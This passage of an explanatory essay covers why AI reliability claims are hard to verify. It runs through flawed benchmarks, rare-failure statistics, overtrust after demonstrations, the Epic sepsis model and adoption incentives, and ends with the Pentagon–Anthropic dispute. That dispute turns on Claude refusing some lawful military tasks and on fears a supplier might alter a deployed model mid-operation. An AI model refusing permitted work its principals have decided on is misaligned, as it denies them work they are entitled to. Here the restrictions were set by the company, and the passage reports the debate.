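Finally, the tests contain mistakes. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, every agent's success rate rose significantly. Calibration improved too, because an agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

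OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes similar trouble in a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions for 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only particular ways of writing the code, so many correct solutions failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

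The flawed problems in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer would score 84%, and nobody could use the benchmark to distinguish a system that is 99% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable. The true share of flawed problems could be higher, because the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with. It probably missed problems with tests loose enough to accept wrong code, since o3 would likely have passed them.

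Testers can deal with some of these errors by examining every apparent failure, which is feasible when failures are rare. But when the answer key accepts a wrong answer, testers see no failure to examine. To support a claim of one failure in 100,000, a company would need 300,000 cases and a way of checking them that almost never misses a mistake.

### Whether other evidence can fill the gap

If real emergencies are too rare, the power company can simulate them. Butler and Finelli accept that this can work for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly, because the amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs, not the number of hours. In their example, an aircraft program would need 1.14 million years of testing if it received ten inputs a second, but only 16 days if it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. A model that decides on emergency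 shutdowns is much closer to the program with monthly inputs. Even if it needs ten seconds for each decision, a hundred copies could run 300,000 simulated emergencies in about eight hours.

By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they warned that the simulator and the method of judging the answers then become the sources of doubt. Suppose one real emergency in 1,000 is of a kind the simulator never produces, and the model fails on all of these. Its failure rate in real emergencies is then at least one in 1,000, however many simulated ones it has handled correctly. Simulation can therefore provide enough cases, but the company still needs some other reason to believe that they cover what happens in a real plant.

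Near-misses and minor accidents offer evidence from the real world. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 1.6 million miles without a crash, a month's driving for the 100 cars, would show with 95% confidence that the cars crash no more often than people do. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but the cars' death rate can be inferred from their crash rate only if the same ratio holds for them. A self-driving car might avoid most small collisions in car parks and still, very occasionally, fail to detect a lorry. When Blanco and colleagues compared Google's test cars with human drivers in 2016, they found signs that the test cars had fewer minor crashes, but they had data on too few miles to draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

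If a reactor model often comes close to a wrong decision, these near-misses give the company good reason to stop using it. A lack of near-misses is weaker evidence in the model's favor, especially if the model can be completely wrong with full confidence.

A company could also combine its trial with what it knew beforehand. In Bayesian statistics, a method for updating beliefs with evidence, it would multiply its prior odds by the ratio of the chances:

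new odds = prior odds × (chance of the result with the better model ÷ chance with the worse one)

Suppose a developer's last ten models all turned out to have five nines. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product from such a process will also succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n attempts. For ten successes, that is 92%, or odds of 11 to 1. If the only alternative is a two-nines model, a clean trial of 100 cases raises the odds to 30 to 1, so the company can be 97% sure that it has the better model. But the remaining 3% chance of a model that fails once in 100 uses accounts for most of the risk. It brings the overall failure rate to about one in 3,000, some thirty times worse than the company wanted.

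A trial of 1,000 cases would practically rule out the two-nines model, but models with three or four nines could still pass it. The assumption about the developer's record is also generous. No AI developer has a series of general-purpose models shown to have five nines, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific basis. Expert analysis is a doubtful substitute. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that expensive analyses concluding that an accident is extremely improbable are often wrong, even when nobody acted in bad faith.

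Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically, rather than estimate from a trial, that a program has a property, such as never opening a valve unless two separate modules agree. Johnson and Butler of NASA argue in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if the system is designed for it from the start. Proofs can contain errors, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in the plant. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were disappointed that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such data, a company can't know how much to trust a proof.

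Current AI models are particularly hard to verify by proof, because they learn their behaviour from examples and nobody understands their inner workings in enough detail. For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. They recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means. A reactor could have a conventional circuit that shuts it down above a fixed temperature, whatever the model decides. The company would then need much less evidence about the model, provided that temperature alone is enough to recognise the danger. A self-driving car, however, needs a guard that can recognise pedestrians, and such a guard usually needs AI itself.

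## Why do decision-makers overrate the systems they have seen or been sold?

A power company may have to decide whether to buy a shutdown model that it cannot test on 300,000 real emergencies. Its managers will probably rely on a demonstration and on the accuracy figures in the seller's documents. Both can mislead them, because people often infer too much from a few good answers and a seller has little reason to correct them.

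### How a better model can do worse

Nobody can ask a language model every question it might face, so people ask a few and guess how it will do on the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this guess the human generalization function. It describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to get elementary mathematics right, but draw no conclusion about how well it would answer questions on Japanese literature.

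Success at hard tasks predicts success at easy ones less reliably for AI than for people. A colleague who can do college physics can almost certainly add, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading AI systems match or exceed experts on graduate-level science questions and still fail at some basic tasks.

This matters because people's guesses determine which tasks they give a model. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so a model's score is

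benchmark accuracy = Σ p(x) × t(x)

where p(x) is the share of question x in the benchmark, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. In actual use, p(x) gives way to h(x), the share of question x among those that people choose to ask this particular model. If one model gets everything right that another does, and more besides, it cannot score lower on any benchmark. But it can have a lower accuracy in use, because people may give it harder questions.

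Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the weaker model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic questions, so it makes no mistakes. The same user sees how much the stronger model can do, concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it questions in all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the stronger model gets 200 right and 100 wrong.

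Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. The stronger model answers 100 more questions correctly, so it is still the better choice if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. But if a wrong answer can leave a reactor running when it should have stopped, the user is much better off with the model that only does arithmetic.

The paper proves that, for any two such models, some choice of questions will reverse their ranking, provided that neither model is always right or always wrong. It does not show that people choose questions badly enough to cause a reversal.

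### What the survey found

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to learn how people generalise. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing how a model had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so they concentrated on pairs that were likely to.

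Researchers trained BERT, a small and much older language model, to predict when people would change their minds. Its average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People therefore seem to learn more from a mistake than from a success, as they should, because a trial without errors proves little.

Finally, they used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. For each pair of questions, the score is

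score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where b is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the weight given to mistakes. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so a perfect score is 1. Someone who would use a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer has an α of 99. The scores of four of the models at three such thresholds were:

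| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold but the worst at 99%, where the larger version of Llama 2 also did worse than the smaller one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that when mistakes have serious consequences, these models do worse on the tasks people choose for them.

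The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores, from a sample of only 500 pairs of questions, lie between 0.379 and 0.392. Nobody in the study gave a model any tasks. When α is 99, the score also depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and dividing by the highest possible total removes any credit for getting fewer wrong. GPT-4's score implies that people would have given it a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca's implies nearly the same. If GPT-4 failed half as many questions as Alpaca, people who relied on it would probably still come to less harm.

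The formal argument is therefore more convincing than the measurement. The models tested are also about three years old, and no one seems to have repeated the study with current ones. A repeat could strengthen or weaken the result, since newer models probably fail fewer easy questions but people may expect more of them.

### Which answers impress people

In one of the survey's examples, Llama 2 (70B) worked out which position a footballer was playing after some players swapped places. Respondents who saw this raised their estimate of the model's chances on an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls this kind of inference a fallacy of composition, and suggests that people are more tempted to make it when they think of a model in human terms. A person who is good at one task often has a general ability that helps with others.

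Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI by what humans find easy or hard. Participants in their laboratory experiments did, which distorted their beliefs about AI and could lead them to make poor choices about adopting it. If people treat success on a hard-looking problem as strong evidence of general ability, a seller can impress them by showing a system solve a few such problems, without saying anything false.

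A later experiment found weaker evidence of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Some participants saw the errors on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents each time it succeeded. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only a cent or two more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

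The number of errors also had little effect on the bids. Participants bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool had worked as well for them as in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. On average, they bid too little for the tool that usually worked and nearly the right amount for the one that failed half the time. Caution or doubts about their ability to write instructions for the tool may explain some of this.

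People do not overrate every system they see. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people abandoned simple algorithms after minor mistakes that they would have forgiven in a human adviser. But everyone in Anthis and colleagues' own experiment saw at least one error. A model that is right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing a ten-task demonstration without a mistake, so managers who would react strongly to an error will usually not see one.

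### Fluent answers and early experience

Fluency probably strengthens a good impression. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, argues that people treat chatbots much as they would a friend or a trusted expert because chatbots write fluently and to the point. More direct evidence comes from a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux with an AI that gave parenting advice. Equally unhelpful answers reduced trust and future use significantly more when they were less like what a person would expect to hear. People can therefore trust a system too much when its unhelpful answers sound natural.

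That experiment tested the effect of how natural an answer seemed, and a confident tone may influence people differently. Tone would be a poor guide either way, since the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks were severely overconfident.

Briefly trying a system can make a false impression of it worse. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people overestimated how much time AI would save them on simple tasks. After they used it on two tasks, their estimates became less accurate and they chose AI more often. This finding concerns speed rather than reliability, but a manager who tries a model for an afternoon before approving it is relying on the same kind of experience.

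Professional skill does not always keep people from overrating AI. In a 2023 field experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), access could make the consultants' work worse when a task was beyond what the model did well. Consultants who knew this about a task could have ignored GPT-4 and done no worse than without it, so at least some must have misjudged its limits. Current models can do more than GPT-4 could, but that doesn't make their limits easier to see.

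### The valley of medium reliability

People's beliefs about a system also affect which precautions they take before using it. In the 2018 blog post *The valley of medium reliability*, Cook argues that a moderately reliable system can therefore be more dangerous than an unreliable one. People keep candles and torches where power cuts are common, but may have no candles when the power fails in a place where cuts are rare. Cook makes the same point about flood insurance. Lenders require it on flood plains and people on a mountain don't need it, so the people most at risk live where a flood is possible but has not happened yet.

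Suppose a power company is considering three AI models for emergency shutdowns. The first fails in 10% of emergencies, so the company installs a backup that catches 99 of every 100 failures. With the backup, one emergency in 1,000 goes unhandled. The second model fails in one emergency in 200, but the managers have never seen it fail, so they do without the backup. Emergencies then go unhandled five times as often, even though the second model fails one-twentieth as often as the first. The third model fails in one emergency in 100,000 and would be safe enough without a backup, but the managers cannot tell it from the second.

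The valley exists only if people cut their precautions faster than the failure rate falls. A company that is legally required to install the backup would always be safer with the better model. Cook offers examples rather than data, so it is unclear how often the condition holds. He does give a reason to expect it with AI, which is that its failures get stranger as they get rarer. His search for a design book on Amazon returned adult diapers and a folding bed, while the book itself was nowhere in the results. Precautions based on experience with human mistakes may not catch failures of this kind. (People can also become less watchful once a system is running, which is a separate problem.)

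### When buyers cannot tell good from excellent

A market can fail companies that make excellent systems, even though they seem to have every reason to prove their quality. The economist George Akerlof explained why in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), using the example of used cars, whose owners know about faults that buyers can't see.

Suppose half the AI systems on a market are excellent and half are adequate. An excellent system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, while an adequate one is worth 40 and costs 30. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer the average value, 70, which is less than an excellent system costs to make, so the makers of excellent systems withdraw. Buyers then realise that only adequate systems are left and offer 40. No excellent systems are sold, even though many buyers would have paid 90 for one.

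This outcome depends on how many systems are excellent. If their share is q, buyers offer

offer = 40 + 60q

and excellent systems stay on the market if the offer is at least 80, which requires q to be at least two-thirds. A trial can help with this. If excellent systems have five nines and adequate ones two, a clean trial of 100 cases raises the chance that a system is excellent from 50% to 73%, as it did for the power company. The buyer can then offer about 84, enough to keep the excellent systems on sale. But more than a third of the adequate systems also pass the trial, and their makers receive the same 84.

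Akerlof's buyers estimate average quality correctly because they know how many bad cars are on the market. Buyers who have watched an impressive demonstration may be more optimistic. If they believe that nine in ten systems are excellent, they will offer 94. The excellent systems then stay on the market, but their makers earn 14 on each sale while the makers of adequate ones earn 64. Developers would have little financial reason to build the more reliable system.

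The lemons argument also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they are selling. An AI developer may not, because rare failures are as hard for it to measure as for anyone else, so even its honest claims can mislead buyers. Suppose ten companies develop equally good models, and each tests its own on a few hundred cases. Some will get better results than others by luck, and a buyer who chooses the model with the best result will tend to find that it performs worse in use than it did in the test.

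### The Epic Sepsis Model

American hospitals had a similar experience with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Epic's documentation, the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

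*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays, yet missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model found 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, 7% of all patients with sepsis.

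Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh criticised this definition as being of little use to hospitals, but didn't accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

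Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the 67% it already missed. The threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, regardless of where a hospital sets its alerts. Epic's best point was that the model might have helped those 183 patients. Whether that justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on what else the doctors would have done with their time.

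The problem was not limited to one hospital. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined independent tests of several Epic models. Their average AUROCs compare with Epic's own figures as follows:

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
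| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

A hospital could not have told from Epic's figures which of these models would perform worse than claimed. The deterioration model performed almost exactly as claimed, while the end-of-life model, for which Epic claimed the best performance of the five, fell well short. For the sepsis model, all 11 independent results were below the range Epic claimed, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues list several possible reasons for the shortfalls besides overstatement, including differences between the patients whose data Epic used to develop its models and those in other hospitals.

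Epic released a second version in 2022, and its claims for this one were much more accurate than those for the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the model scored 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 in the four systems. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. Each health system had adjusted the new model to its own past patients before using it, so the results do not show how well it works without that step.

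Even so, a hospital that expected the second version to be right 90% of the time would be badly wrong. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis patients because they fell ill in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The AUROCs measure how well the model ranked patients over a whole visit. When the researchers instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to 0.75 to 0.86. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many studies evaluate such models patient by patient, and most do not validate them comprehensively.

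This case only partly fits the lemons argument. Buyers relied on a figure they had not checked, but Epic may have believed it too. There is some evidence that better systems lost out. According to the 2026 study, the developers of less common sepsis models, such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, generally report better performance than Epic's second version achieved. However, hospitals may have preferred a model that came with their records software, and these developers' reports may be too optimistic, as Epic's were.

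### Expert buyers, reputation and warranties

Published tests can help the market correct itself, but in this case the correction was slow. Hospitals employ doctors and statisticians who can test a product, and when some of them did, Epic released a better one. But three years passed between the first version's release and the Michigan results, and in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using that version. Even with this expertise, health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, according to the 2026 study.

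The experts also had more cases to study than many buyers do, because sepsis is common. Michigan had 2,552 cases from less than a year of admissions. The hypothetical fleet of 400 reactors, with 40 emergency shutdowns a year, would take 64 years to produce as many emergencies, and a missile-warning system may never encounter a real attack.

Reputation is also an unreliable guide because a system can work well for one buyer and badly for another. The second version's AUROC was 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.82 at Michigan, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital first record a model's predictions without showing them to staff. This takes time and money, but it is far better than discovering the model's failures through patients' deaths. A power company could do the same with a shutdown model, though it might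 wait years for an emergency to test it on.

Warranties could help even when buyers cannot test the systems. Suppose a seller promises to pay 10 for every failure over 1,000 uses. A system that is 99% reliable will fail about ten times, costing its maker 100, while one that is 99.999% reliable will cost its maker only 0.1 on average. If systems with the warranty sell for 100, then after production costs the maker of the less reliable system loses 30 on each sale and the maker of the more reliable one earns almost 20. Only the more reliable system is worth selling with the warranty, so buyers can infer that a system sold with it is highly reliable.

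This works best for frequent, modest failures that both sides can recognise. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about when sepsis begins, and a seller facing a large claim would have good reason to dispute what counts as a failure. Rare emergencies are even harder to cover. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years and the model fails in 1% of those emergencies, the seller will pay out on about one five-year warranty in 200. A small company could offer that warranty with a merely adequate model, expecting never to pay, and if the reactor did melt down, the damage would far exceed the company's assets.

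## What pushes institutions to adopt AI before it is reliable enough?

An institution can know that an AI system fails too often for a job and still gain by using it, because most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose it gains B from each use, a failure causes a loss L, and the institution bears a share s of that loss. Using the system pays if

failure rate × s × L < B

so the institution will accept any failure rate below

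B / (s × L)

If each use of an AI system saves $10 and each failure does $1 million of damage, an institution that bears the full loss will accept at most one failure in 100,000 uses. If it bears only 1% of the loss, it will accept up to one in 1,000. At that higher rate, failures cost the institution an average of $10 per use, which cancels its savings, and cost everyone else $990.

An institution that bears a smaller share of the harm from failures also sees less reason to test. If it accepts one failure in 1,000 cases, it needs only about 3,000 cases without a failure. It can therefore be satisfied with a trial that is a hundred times too short to protect the people at risk.

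An institution's share of the loss from an AI failure depends on the kind of institution and on who gets hurt. A company with $10 million in assets cannot pay more than 1% of the cost of a $1 billion accident. An airline that loses an aircraft also loses passengers and pays more for insurance, so it bears much more of the loss. An army bears a much larger share when a faulty system kills its own soldiers than when it kills foreign civilians. The official who approved the system may bear none of the loss because they moved to another post before it failed.

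The model assumes that the institution knows the failure rate. If its managers have watched an impressive demonstration and think the system fails a tenth as often as it does, their error multiplies the effect of bearing only part of the loss. An institution that bears 1% of the loss would then accept a system that fails once in 100 uses.

### Competition

An institution with rivals may lose far more by waiting than the $10 it would have saved on each use. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes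 a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster for that team.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

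safety level = μ / (e × n)

(If this comes to more than 1, they take every precaution.) Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
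| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In a model of teams racing to build AI, the risk of disaster falls when capability matters more than cutting corners and when teams mind losing less. The risk usually rises with the number of teams and, surprisingly, also rises when teams know more about capabilities. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, a measure of how much teams mind losing, up to a maximum of 1. A large lead therefore lets the strongest team be careful, but if its lead is narrow, it cuts precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it.

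The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, one winner takes everything and each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. The model fits an arms race or a race between AI developers better than it fits most purchases. A hospital that buys a sepsis prediction tool a year after its neighbour, for example, loses very little.

People seem to behave similarly when they play such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more in the short term, but it added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The paper attributes the unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, rather than to risk preferences alone. The players bore this risk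 themselves, so the explanation cannot be that most of the loss would fall on others.

### Adoption targets and harmless failures

Institutions also create internal pressure by setting targets for how many people use AI or how soon. A manager who has to meet such a target benefits from every use, whether or not the output is right. Rare failures will seldom show up in the monthly figures. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses and a department uses it 300 times a month, there is a 74% chance of no failures in a given month.

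When failures do happen, people can get used to them. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened before the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, a problem the designers had not expected. After each safe return, engineers and managers loosened their standard a little, without having to decide to gamble, and they came to treat some damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

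The 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger's last were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance that the first 24 all succeeded.

The same thing could happen with an AI system whose mistakes are usually harmless. Suppose a power company's model sometimes misreads instruments, and one misreading in 100 leads to an accident. The operators have about a 61% chance of seeing 50 misreadings without an accident. By then they may have stopped investigating misreadings, although the model is no safer than it was at the start. They would have wrongly concluded from dozens of failures that misreadings are safe to ignore, whereas people in Cook's valley of medium reliability drop their precautions because they have never seen a failure.

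### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The American military is under several of these pressures. In the 9 January AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". He tells the department's leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth estimates neither risk and does not distinguish between uses. The strategy covers AI assistants for three million staff and agents that would help with everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Moving fast may well be right for the assistants, since a bad draft wastes a few minutes, but that is no basis for deciding what failure rate to accept in an attack.

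The strategy makes the department's ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release a primary criterion for buying models. Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. This could mean that he considers testing a blocker, or that he wants to remove whatever delays testing, which would do no harm. But he also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, presumably including many of the department's own testing rules. A US national security memorandum issued after the January strategy addresses AI assurance.

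Most of the targets concern speed and use. The department's AI office has to report monthly on deployment speed and rank projects by "speed and impact". Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. A good measure of mission impact would reflect some failures, but Hegseth does not name failure rate as a measure.

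### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. The department had already been demanding the same of Anthropic for months. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company's terms for the department ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

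The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed timeline. In talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop them. Otherwise, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop working with it, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

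Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because he considers it incompatible with democratic values. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, might prove critical to national defence, but objected to them because today's frontier AI systems (the most capable ones) are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

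Amodei's claim fits the evidence that AI agents fail far more often in tests than any safety standard allows. But those tests involve software and customer service, and Amodei did not give a failure rate for Claude. He also did not say how reliable an autonomous weapon would have to be, so the department could not know when his objection would no longer apply.

The department held that the military decides how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier may have a veto. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war, that its terms constrained the department more than the law does, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at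 a December meeting, the company had said the department would have to call it in real time to ask for an exception. If so, the complaint was reasonable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to grant one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more generally that a supplier who keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the military.

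Other reasons held up less well in court. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Neither is one of the two restrictions in the court's account.

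Government lawyers also argued that the size and opacity of AI models limit how well the department can evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). But the same would be true of models from Anthropic's competitors. If the department cannot examine a model closely enough to rule out sabotage, it will also have trouble showing that any model is reliable enough to choose targets, especially within 30 days.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out of six months for the department and some others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them:

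- In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the law in question covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She added that the department remains free to choose its suppliers.
- In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor for openly enforcing restrictions it dislikes.

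The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Department of War has been replacing Claude, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move was nearly complete.

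According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the appeals court majority said the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If the military requires a system to carry out every lawful order, each refusal is a failure. The department was worried about these refusals, while Amodei was worried about a system that attacks when it shouldn't. A buyer who counts only refusals as failures will prefer the most compliant model, even if it makes more mistakes.

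This does not mean the department planned to let Claude choose targets alone. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military said humans make the final decisions. The department wanted the right to decide for itself, but it is unknown whether it would have used that right for autonomous weapons.

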